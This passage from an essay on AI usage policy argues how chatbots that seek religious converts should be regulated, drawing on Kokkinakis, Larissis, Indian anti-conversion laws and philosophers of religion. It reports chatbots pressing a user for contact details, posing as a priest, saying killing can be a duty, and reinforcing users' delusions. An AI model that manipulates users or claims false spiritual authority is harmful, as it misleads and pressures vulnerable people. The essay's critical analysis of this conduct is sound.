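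A rule based on official advice would ban all four claims, including one that turned out to be an accurate warning and one that large studies support. A rule based on evidence would ban only the claim about infertility. A claim's falsity therefore justifies the uneven effect on the activist when the claim is specific, strong evidence contradicts it, and believing it could seriously harm people. These conditions are not unique to medicine and would also justify banning a false claim about a car's brakes.

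Someone still has to decide when evidence is strong. Facebook got this wrong in February 2021, when it began removing claims that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the virus's origin was still an open question. Because Facebook had announced the rule, critics knew what it was removing and could object. An AI company can make similar mistakes easier to correct by publishing a list of the health claims it treats as false, citing studies by independent teams, and reviewing the list when new results appear.

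A drawback of the rule based on evidence is that it permits frightening claims that nobody has tested yet. It should probably still permit them from someone who sells nothing, because early warnings about real dangers look much the same as false alarms. But a seller who profits from the fear should have to produce evidence first, as American law already requires of the shop. If the activist's chatbot also sells a herbal alternative to the vaccine, the activist should have to produce evidence for the warning as well as the remedy.

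## Is there a principled reason to treat proselytizing differently?

Some of the grounds for special rules on political, commercial and health persuasion seem to apply even more strongly to religion. Nobody can test its central claims, such as that baptism saves a soul, the way scientists can test whether a vaccine causes infertility. Converts may lose their families, and no board licenses missionaries. But human rights law protects the freedom to preach and to convert, and governments that restrict it have often used their laws against small religions.

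### Chatbots that seek converts

All the major religions now have chatbots, and most of these answer questions from believers or the curious. Adam James Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University, who interviewed 28 British faith leaders about AI, describe several in Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026). Individuals and organisations set up most of them without official approval from religious leaders.

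Some of these chatbots try to win converts. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria and claims almost nine million members, runs one called Apostle Stephen. When Fenton asked about the church's congregations in Coventry, the chatbot first asked for a name, an email address and a phone number, and asked again when Fenton declined. It then set out seven steps to being born again, led Fenton through a prayer for salvation, and asked for the contact details once more.

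In Australia, the ministry CV Global reported success with its JesusBot in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. According to FaithTech Create, JesusBot works alongside human evangelists, discussing Christianity with users and guiding them towards "faith decisions". Churches can also buy ready-made chatbots. WORLD's *Christian tech company purchases ministry-focused AI chatbot* describes Faith Assistant, which churches use to answer website visitors at any hour and put them in touch with staff. Presumably each church decides whether to use it to seek converts.

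Missionary organisations want to go further. According to Evangelical Focus' *The use of AI in proclamation evangelism*, a text from the Lausanne Movement, a global evangelical network, suggests that algorithms could target audiences with the gospel through their social media feeds.

Online evangelism was cheap even before generative AI. In 2015, Christianity Today's *Do Digital Decisions Disciple* reported that one ministry, GMO, spent less than five cents each time it showed someone its message. GMO had counted more than 135 million "indicated decisions" since 2004. If 2% of those lasted, that would be 2.7 million people, but nobody knows the true share. Mormon missionaries working online had about 30 converts in the time door-to-door missionaries had six. Some of that difference may be because people who write to a missionary are already interested.

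### Witness and pressure in European law

The leading case on proselytizing is *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1993. Greek authorities had arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, more than sixty times for proselytism. In 1986 he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki at her home in Crete and talked to her about pacifism and the Bible for about fifteen minutes. Her husband, the cantor of a local Orthodox church, told the police.

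Greek law made it a crime to intrude on people's religious beliefs by offering inducements, by fraud, or by exploiting their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. An appeal court convicted Kokkinakis partly because he had analysed Scripture so skilfully that Kyriakaki, who lacked a grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him. She testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

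The European court ruled by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. It held that this freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change religion would probably remain "a dead letter". The court distinguished bearing witness from improper proselytism, following a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches. Improper proselytism might mean offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had only repeated the words of the law, without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

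The majority accepted the law as long as it punished only improper proselytism. Judge Pettiti, in his partly concurring opinion (1993), considered the law itself a violation. Judge Valticos, in his dissent, defended it as a protection against the "rape of the beliefs of others" (Lexploria).

The Greek appeal court's complaint resembles the common worry that AI can out-argue ordinary people on any subject. *Kokkinakis* suggests that a speaker's superior skill doesn't make persuasion improper. A language model has a far greater advantage than Minos Kokkinakis had, but it also has an advantage when it argues for a political party or a product.

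In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the same court considered the convictions of three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert civilians and airmen under their command. It upheld the convictions that concerned the airmen, because subordinates may find it hard to walk away from an officer or may feel obliged to agree. It ruled for the officers on the convictions that concerned civilians. One civilian, who later cut her ties with the officers' church, was distressed because her marriage was breaking down, but the court was not convinced that she needed special protection or that the officers had put improper pressure on her.

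A church that uses a chatbot to write to its neighbours has no power over them. But an employer could add invitations to Bible study to the assistant that handles holiday requests, and staff might wonder who reads their answers. *Larissis* therefore supports a rule against using a chatbot to convert people over whom its operator has power. The same reasoning would support barring a manager from using one to recruit staff to a political party or an atheist group.

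### Laws that reach conversion online

India's constitution protects the right to "propagate" religion. In 1977 its Supreme Court ruled against Stanislaus, a Catholic priest, and upheld two states' laws against conversion by force, fraud or inducement. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary of the ruling, people may spread a religion by explaining its tenets, but have no right to convert someone else. This distinction is hard to apply to persuasion, because many people explain their religion hoping that listeners will adopt it.

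Some Indian states have extended their anti-conversion laws to the internet. *The Rajasthan Prohibition of Unlawful Conversion of Religion Act, 2025* (Rajasthan Gazette, 2025) bans "online solicitation", which it defines as persuading someone to convert "through virtual mode". The definition requires no lie, threat or gift. The usual prison sentence is seven to fourteen years. The minimum rises to twenty years for "mass conversion", defined as converting two or more people, and a chatbot could reach that number quickly. The Act counts companies as persons and also punishes anyone who aids a conversion, so the chatbot's developer might also be accused.

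Under the Act, returning to one's ancestral religion doesn't count as conversion. So a Hindu group's chatbot could persuade a new Christian to return to Hinduism, but a church's chatbot could not persuade a Hindu to leave. Although the Act names no religion, it is viewpoint-based in effect. It also covers only conversion "from one religion to another", so it may not apply to an atheist group. The Hitavada's *Chhattisgarh Freedom of Religion (Amendment) Bill-2026 becomes law* describes a second state law that covers conversion through digital means and exempts reconversion. Uttarakhand's legislature passed a bill against promoting conversion on social media and messaging apps, but the governor returned it over clerical errors, according to The Week's *Uttarakhand governor returns Bill against forced conversion to state govt* (2025).

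*The Maharashtra Freedom of Religion Act, 2026* (Maharashtra Government Gazette, 2026) has no clause on the internet but defines its terms very broadly. It defines forbidden "allurement" to include offers of divine healing and "glorifying" one religion over another, and coercion to include threats of divine displeasure. A chatbot that called Christ the only way to heaven could break this law. A convert's relatives may complain to the police, and the accused must prove that the conversion was lawful.

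Supporters say such laws protect people from force and fraud, which do occur. In what was reportedly the first case under Maharashtra's law, police accused a 22-year-old man of pressuring his underage partner to convert. But *Maharashtra's anti-conversion law* (Suryawanshi, 2026) also describes a minister who claimed there had been more than 100,000 complaints of "love jihad", a term for relationships allegedly meant to bring about conversion. The minister's own department had a committee that reportedly found no complaints of forced conversion.

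Christians have often been accused under India's anti-conversion laws. CSI's *India's Supreme Court to review anti-conversion laws after 400 arrests in 2025* reports a Christian advocacy group's count of more than 400 Christians arrested that year and over 125 still in jail. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to the laws to a three-judge bench. D'Souza's *6 years* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by August and that such laws had spread to 13 states. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Beyond Procedural Relief* argues that the laws conflict with a treaty India has ratified, under which governments may act against coercion but not against vaguely defined inducements.

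Indian judges sometimes protect missionaries. In October 2026, the Bombay High Court said that people accused of pressing a couple to become Christians were merely promoting their religion, and that this did not mean they had outraged anyone's religious feelings, according to Hindustan Times' *Insisting on conversion not insult to religious beliefs* (2026). Police had registered the case in January, before Maharashtra's new law, so the ruling may not help later defendants.

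China controls who may preach online. *Holy Firewalls* (Zhu, 2025) translates a September 2025 code that lets clergy preach only on the licensed websites and apps of legally established religious bodies. They may not spread religious ideas to minors online or livestream services. Zhu says the code also bans AI evangelism, but the code's article on AI, as translated, is less clear and may only forbid clergy from using AI for illegal information and activities. According to *NARA Explains Regulations on Online Conduct of Religious Clergy* (Cui, 2025), officials say the code keeps the online religious sphere harmonious and protects the rights of clergy.

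Soon after the code appeared, the authorities detained pastors of Zion Church, one of the country's largest unofficial Protestant congregations. *China*, an account on ecoi.net, connects the arrests with the code, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the code was their legal basis. A rule that lets only approved organisations preach excludes any church the state refuses to approve.

An AI company could repeat one of these governments' mistakes by letting complaints from the majority decide whom it investigates. Kokkinakis argued that nobody could imagine Greece prosecuting an Orthodox Christian for luring away a Catholic. Suppose that 90% of a town belongs to an established church and the rest to a new religion, and that each group's chatbot invites 1,000 randomly chosen residents to join. If 5% of the recipients who belong to the other religion complain, the new religion's chatbot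 receives 45 complaints and the established church's receives 5, even if their messages are equally polite. Reviewers should therefore read a chatbot's messages before they count the complaints about it.

### Four arguments for stricter rules

Listeners can't look up whether a proselytizer's central claims are true, which is one argument for restricting proselytizing. It also means that nobody can show that a convert has made a mistake. A useless supplement leaves its buyer worse off even if she never finds out, but no moderator can determine whether baptism leaves someone better or worse off.

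Some religious claims can't be checked, but neither can an atheist's claim that death is the end, a Marxist's that history leads to communism, or a self-help teacher's that the universe rewards positive thinking. All these groups also make claims that people can check. A church can lie or tell the truth about how much money it expects from members, whether they must shun relatives who leave, and whether the people in its healing testimonials exist. An AI company can punish lies about these things without judging whether the church's doctrine is true.

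The second argument is that people who convert can lose their family and their sense of who they are. The people whom the convert leaves often cause this loss. If a father threatens to disown his daughter for becoming a Muslim, a ban on persuading her would let him decide what she may hear. People who leave a religion can lose just as much. An atheist who talks a Jehovah's Witness out of the faith may separate him from his parents.

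Self-help movements can do similar damage. NXIVM, an American company that sold self-improvement courses, drew some members away from their families, and a jury convicted its founder of sex trafficking and racketeering in 2019. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to give people time to decide, and so a reason for chatbots not to ask for a life-changing commitment in the first conversation, whether to a religion, a closed political group or a guru.

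The third argument is that people who seek religion are often grieving or lonely. Some users may also be unwell. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions an analysis of 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots reinforced delusions. Some users believed they were in contact with the universe or a higher power. These cases concern delusion, not conversion, and 43 selected cases can't show how common such delusions are.

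*Larissis* suggests that distress alone is not enough to make an invitation improper. A widow can still judge a religion while she is grieving, and that may be when she most wants to talk about it. But a chatbot shouldn't bring up her husband's death whenever she hesitates. That would be equally wrong if the chatbot were selling her a cruise or recruiting her to an extremist party.

The fourth argument is that machines can pose as spiritual authorities. In 2024, Catholic Answers, an advocacy group in California, launched "Father Justin", an avatar dressed as a priest. It could hear confessions and offer absolution, and it allegedly told someone that babies could be baptized with Gatorade. After complaints, the group presented it as a lay theologian instead. Open Forum also cites Canadian reporting on chatbots that imitate the Hindu god Krishna, several of which said that killing is acceptable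 if it is one's duty. These chatbots mainly serve believers, but a missionary could use the same kind of persona on strangers.

An AI label doesn't fully solve this problem, because a user may know that she is talking to a machine and still believe that God speaks through it. A less dramatic version of the problem is a chatbot that presents one tradition's view as everybody's. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* reports that the Bible Society tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and found that they often presented one interpretation as definitive, most commonly a US evangelical one.

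A company that bans false claims of expertise, as Google does, can extend the ban to clergy without ruling on theology. It can ask whether the church that a chatbot claims to represent gave it the title. No one can check whether Krishna authorized a chatbot to speak as him. For chatbots that imitate sacred figures, the company could instead require the operator to state plainly that the model is imitating the figure and which group wrote its instructions.

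### Three arguments for lighter rules

Freedom of conscience belongs to the listener as well as the missionary, because someone who never hears a case for another religion has little practical chance to choose it. But *Kokkinakis* concerned a government that punished a man for proselytizing, and the argument is weaker against a company, whose rejected customers can still proselytize without its product. The European Convention protects non-religious beliefs as well as religion, so the argument extends to atheists, and it would be odd to deny it to socialists.

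The second argument is that outsiders have no business judging religious truth. In the 1944 Supreme Court case *United States v. Ballard*, prosecutors had charged Edna and Donald Ballard, leaders of the "I AM" movement, with mail fraud. The Ballards had raised money by claiming, among other things, that they could heal incurable diseases. The trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the Ballards sincerely believed their claims. An appeals court thought the jury should also have decided whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a jury could then convict people for doctrines it found hard to believe.

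Chief Justice Harlan Stone, dissenting, thought that prosecutors should be able to prove that the cures had never happened. Justice Robert Jackson, also dissenting, wanted to drop the case, partly because he doubted that jurors could judge whether people believed something without considering whether it was believable. An AI company could sensibly follow the majority in not judging whether religious doctrine is true, and follow Stone in treating claims about cures as factual claims that can be disproved.

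The sincerity test is harder to apply to a chatbot, which can make religious claims that nobody holds. A church may sincerely teach that unbelievers are lost, and its chatbot can repeat this. But if the chatbot writes, "God has told me that your son will fall ill unless you join by Friday," no member of the church believed this beforehand, and the church may not know that the chatbot said it. A company can ask the operator whether it taught this claim and endorses it, and can then treat an invented revelation as deceit without deciding whether God ever speaks to anyone.

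The last argument is that some believers have a duty to share their faith. Many Christians cite the Great Commission, Jesus's instruction to make disciples of all nations, and many Muslims consider inviting others to Islam an obligation. A ban on proselytizing would burden them much more than it would burden Jews, who seldom seek converts. Still, missionaries fulfilled this duty for centuries without language models. A vegan or a climate activist may also feel bound to persuade others, and feeling that duty doesn't make their persistence more welcome. The argument is a reason for a company not to ban proselytizing when a milder rule would do, but it doesn't justify exempting missionaries from rules that everyone else follows.

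The table shows how far each argument extends beyond religion.

| Argument | Atheist advocacy | Political ideologies | Self-help movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the core claims | Yes, on God and the afterlife | Often, on values and distant predictions | Often, on purpose and destiny |
| Joining can cost family and identity | Yes, for people who leave a strict religion | In closed groups | In closed groups |
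| Recruits are often grieving or lonely | Sometimes | Sometimes, especially in extremist groups | Often |
| A machine may pose as a spiritual authority | Seldom | Seldom, though it may pose as a leader | Yes, as a guru or healer |
| Conscience needs freedom to hear and choose | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they teach a way of life |
| Outsiders shouldn't judge the truth | Yes, on God and the afterlife | On values, not on facts | On meaning, not on health or income |
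| Some speakers feel a duty to persuade | Sometimes | Often | Seldom |

### Is religion special at all?

None of the seven arguments applies only to religion. Legal philosophers have debated whether any argument does, though mostly to decide whether believers deserve exemptions from general laws.

Brian Leiter's 2013 book *Why Tolerate Religion?* describes religion as combining demands that believers must obey whatever the consequences with beliefs they hold regardless of ordinary evidence. Leiter compares a Sikh boy who must carry a ceremonial dagger with a boy whose family hands down a knife from father to son. If a school bans weapons, only the Sikh has much chance of an exemption, and Leiter finds no moral reason for the difference. On this view, a pastor who wants to send 5,000 personalized letters about a ballot measure deserves the same answer from OpenAI as a trade union making the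 same request.

Christopher Eisgruber and Lawrence Sager agree in *Religious Freedom and the Constitution* (2007) that religion deserves no privileges, but they think it needs special protection against discrimination because majorities so often treat unfamiliar faiths with hostility or neglect. The arrests of Kokkinakis support their view. Before restricting a missionary's chatbot, a company that followed their approach would ask whether it would restrict a self-help teacher's chatbot that behaved the same way.

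Andrew Koppelman defends special treatment for religion in *Defending American Religious Neutrality* (2013). He argues that religion serves many goods, including consolation, moral guidance and contact with something beyond the human world, and that no substitute category captures them all. "Conscience" is too narrow because many people worship out of love or habit rather than obligation. Koppelman therefore thinks a state may use religion as a rough stand-in for these goods, provided it doesn't prefer one faith to another. This could justify a lighter rule for religion in an AI usage policy, but the company would have to decide whether a meditation app or a new movement qualifies. American appeals courts have struggled with a similar problem in cases about advertisements on buses.

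Cécile Laborde's approach in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) is the most useful for a usage policy. She separates religion into the features that matter for different laws and looks for the same features elsewhere. For example, a belief may be central to someone's integrity, a group may have power over its members, or a doctrine may be inaccessible to people who don't share it. A company could break down its concerns about chatbots in the same way. If it worries about groups that cut members off from their families, it can write a rule against concealing that practice. The rule would cover a group like NXIVM and a strict church that cuts members off, but not an ordinary parish.

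Koppelman could object that such a list will always miss something. That is a serious problem for a constitution, which is hard to amend, but less so for a usage policy, which companies rewrite every year or two. And if religion isn't special enough to justify an exemption, a critic of missionaries needs to argue why it should be singled out for a ban.

### Codes written by missionaries

Missionaries have written rules for themselves, some stricter than any AI company's. In 2011 the World Council of Churches, the Vatican's office for interreligious dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance published *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World*. It affirms mission but rejects deception, coercion, financial incentives and the exploitation of poverty. It asks Christians who offer healing not to exploit people's need for it. It also calls changing religion a decisive step that requires enough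 time for reflection and preparation.

Apostle Stephen's prayer for salvation, a few minutes after a question about addresses, is hard to reconcile with that last principle. The churches and the Indian legislatures both object to "allurement". The churches mean gifts and money, while Maharashtra also includes praise of one's own religion. The churches' narrower meaning leaves missionaries free to explain why they think their faith is true.

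Elmer Thiessen, a Canadian philosopher, defends proselytizing in *The Ethics of Evangelism*, also from 2011. Thiessen argues that critics often condemn in missionaries what they accept from advertisers and politicians, and proposes criteria for distinguishing ethical attempts to convert people from unethical ones. The criteria rule out inducements, lies, and physical, psychological or social coercion. They also require missionaries to care about the whole person and to allow other groups to proselytize too. Almost all of them could also apply to persuasion by a political party or a gym. Some are too vague for a moderator to apply, since much honest preaching involves strong feeling and people will disagree about when that becomes psychological coercion.

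Ministries have begun to apply such ideas to AI. Need Him Global's *Artificial Intelligence in Evangelism and Faith* criticizes faith groups whose chatbots are designed to generate "salvations" without real human connection, and argues that "cornering" visitors often leaves them more confused about faith. ExploreGod's *Faithful Innovation* welcomes AI as a tool for the Great Commission but promises to keep people involved. These organisations have theological reasons for this view, since they believe the Holy Spirit works through people. Their criticism is still useful to an AI company because it comes from groups that want more converts and can't easily be accused of hostility to religion.

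A company shouldn't enforce every religious code, however. The Sikhs' governing committee has banned generative AI from depicting the gurus and scriptures. KhalsaGPT's developers have stopped active work on their Sikh chatbot because they worried about inaccurate answers. If other Sikhs wanted to build one against the committee's wishes, a company that refused them for that reason would be taking sides within the religion over who may speak for it. The company can still check whether an organisation has authorized a chatbot to speak in its name.

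### What kind of rule the arguments support

The arguments for stricter rules don't justify a ban on automated proselytizing, or even a rule that applies only to religion. They do support several conduct rules for any chatbot that asks people to change their way of life:

1. It names the organisation behind it and the tradition or movement it speaks for.
2. It claims no office that the organisation hasn't given it, and no revelation that the organisation doesn't stand behind.
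3. It answers truthfully about what members must pay, do and give up, and about what happens to those who leave.
4. It doesn't withhold help, or offer gifts, to obtain a commitment.
5. It leaves time between the first conversation and any commitment, and offers contact with a person.
6. Nobody uses it on people over whom they have power, such as employees or prisoners.

Some of these rules repeat what companies already require, but the third and fifth would be new. The fifth is the easiest to question, because nobody has measured how often people regret conversions that began with a chatbot, and some Christians believe that delay endangers the soul. The chatbot could still pray on the first day with anyone who asks.

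The arguments for lighter rules support one instruction about religion, that moderators should not judge whether a doctrine is true. It would protect a church's creed and an atheist's denial of God equally, but not false claims about cancer or membership fees.

Apostle Stephen would not have to change its beliefs to comply. It could still explain the seven steps and say the prayer with a visitor who wanted it. But it would have to give Fenton the addresses in Coventry without requiring a phone number, and if Fenton asked about joining, it should suggest visiting one of the congregations first.
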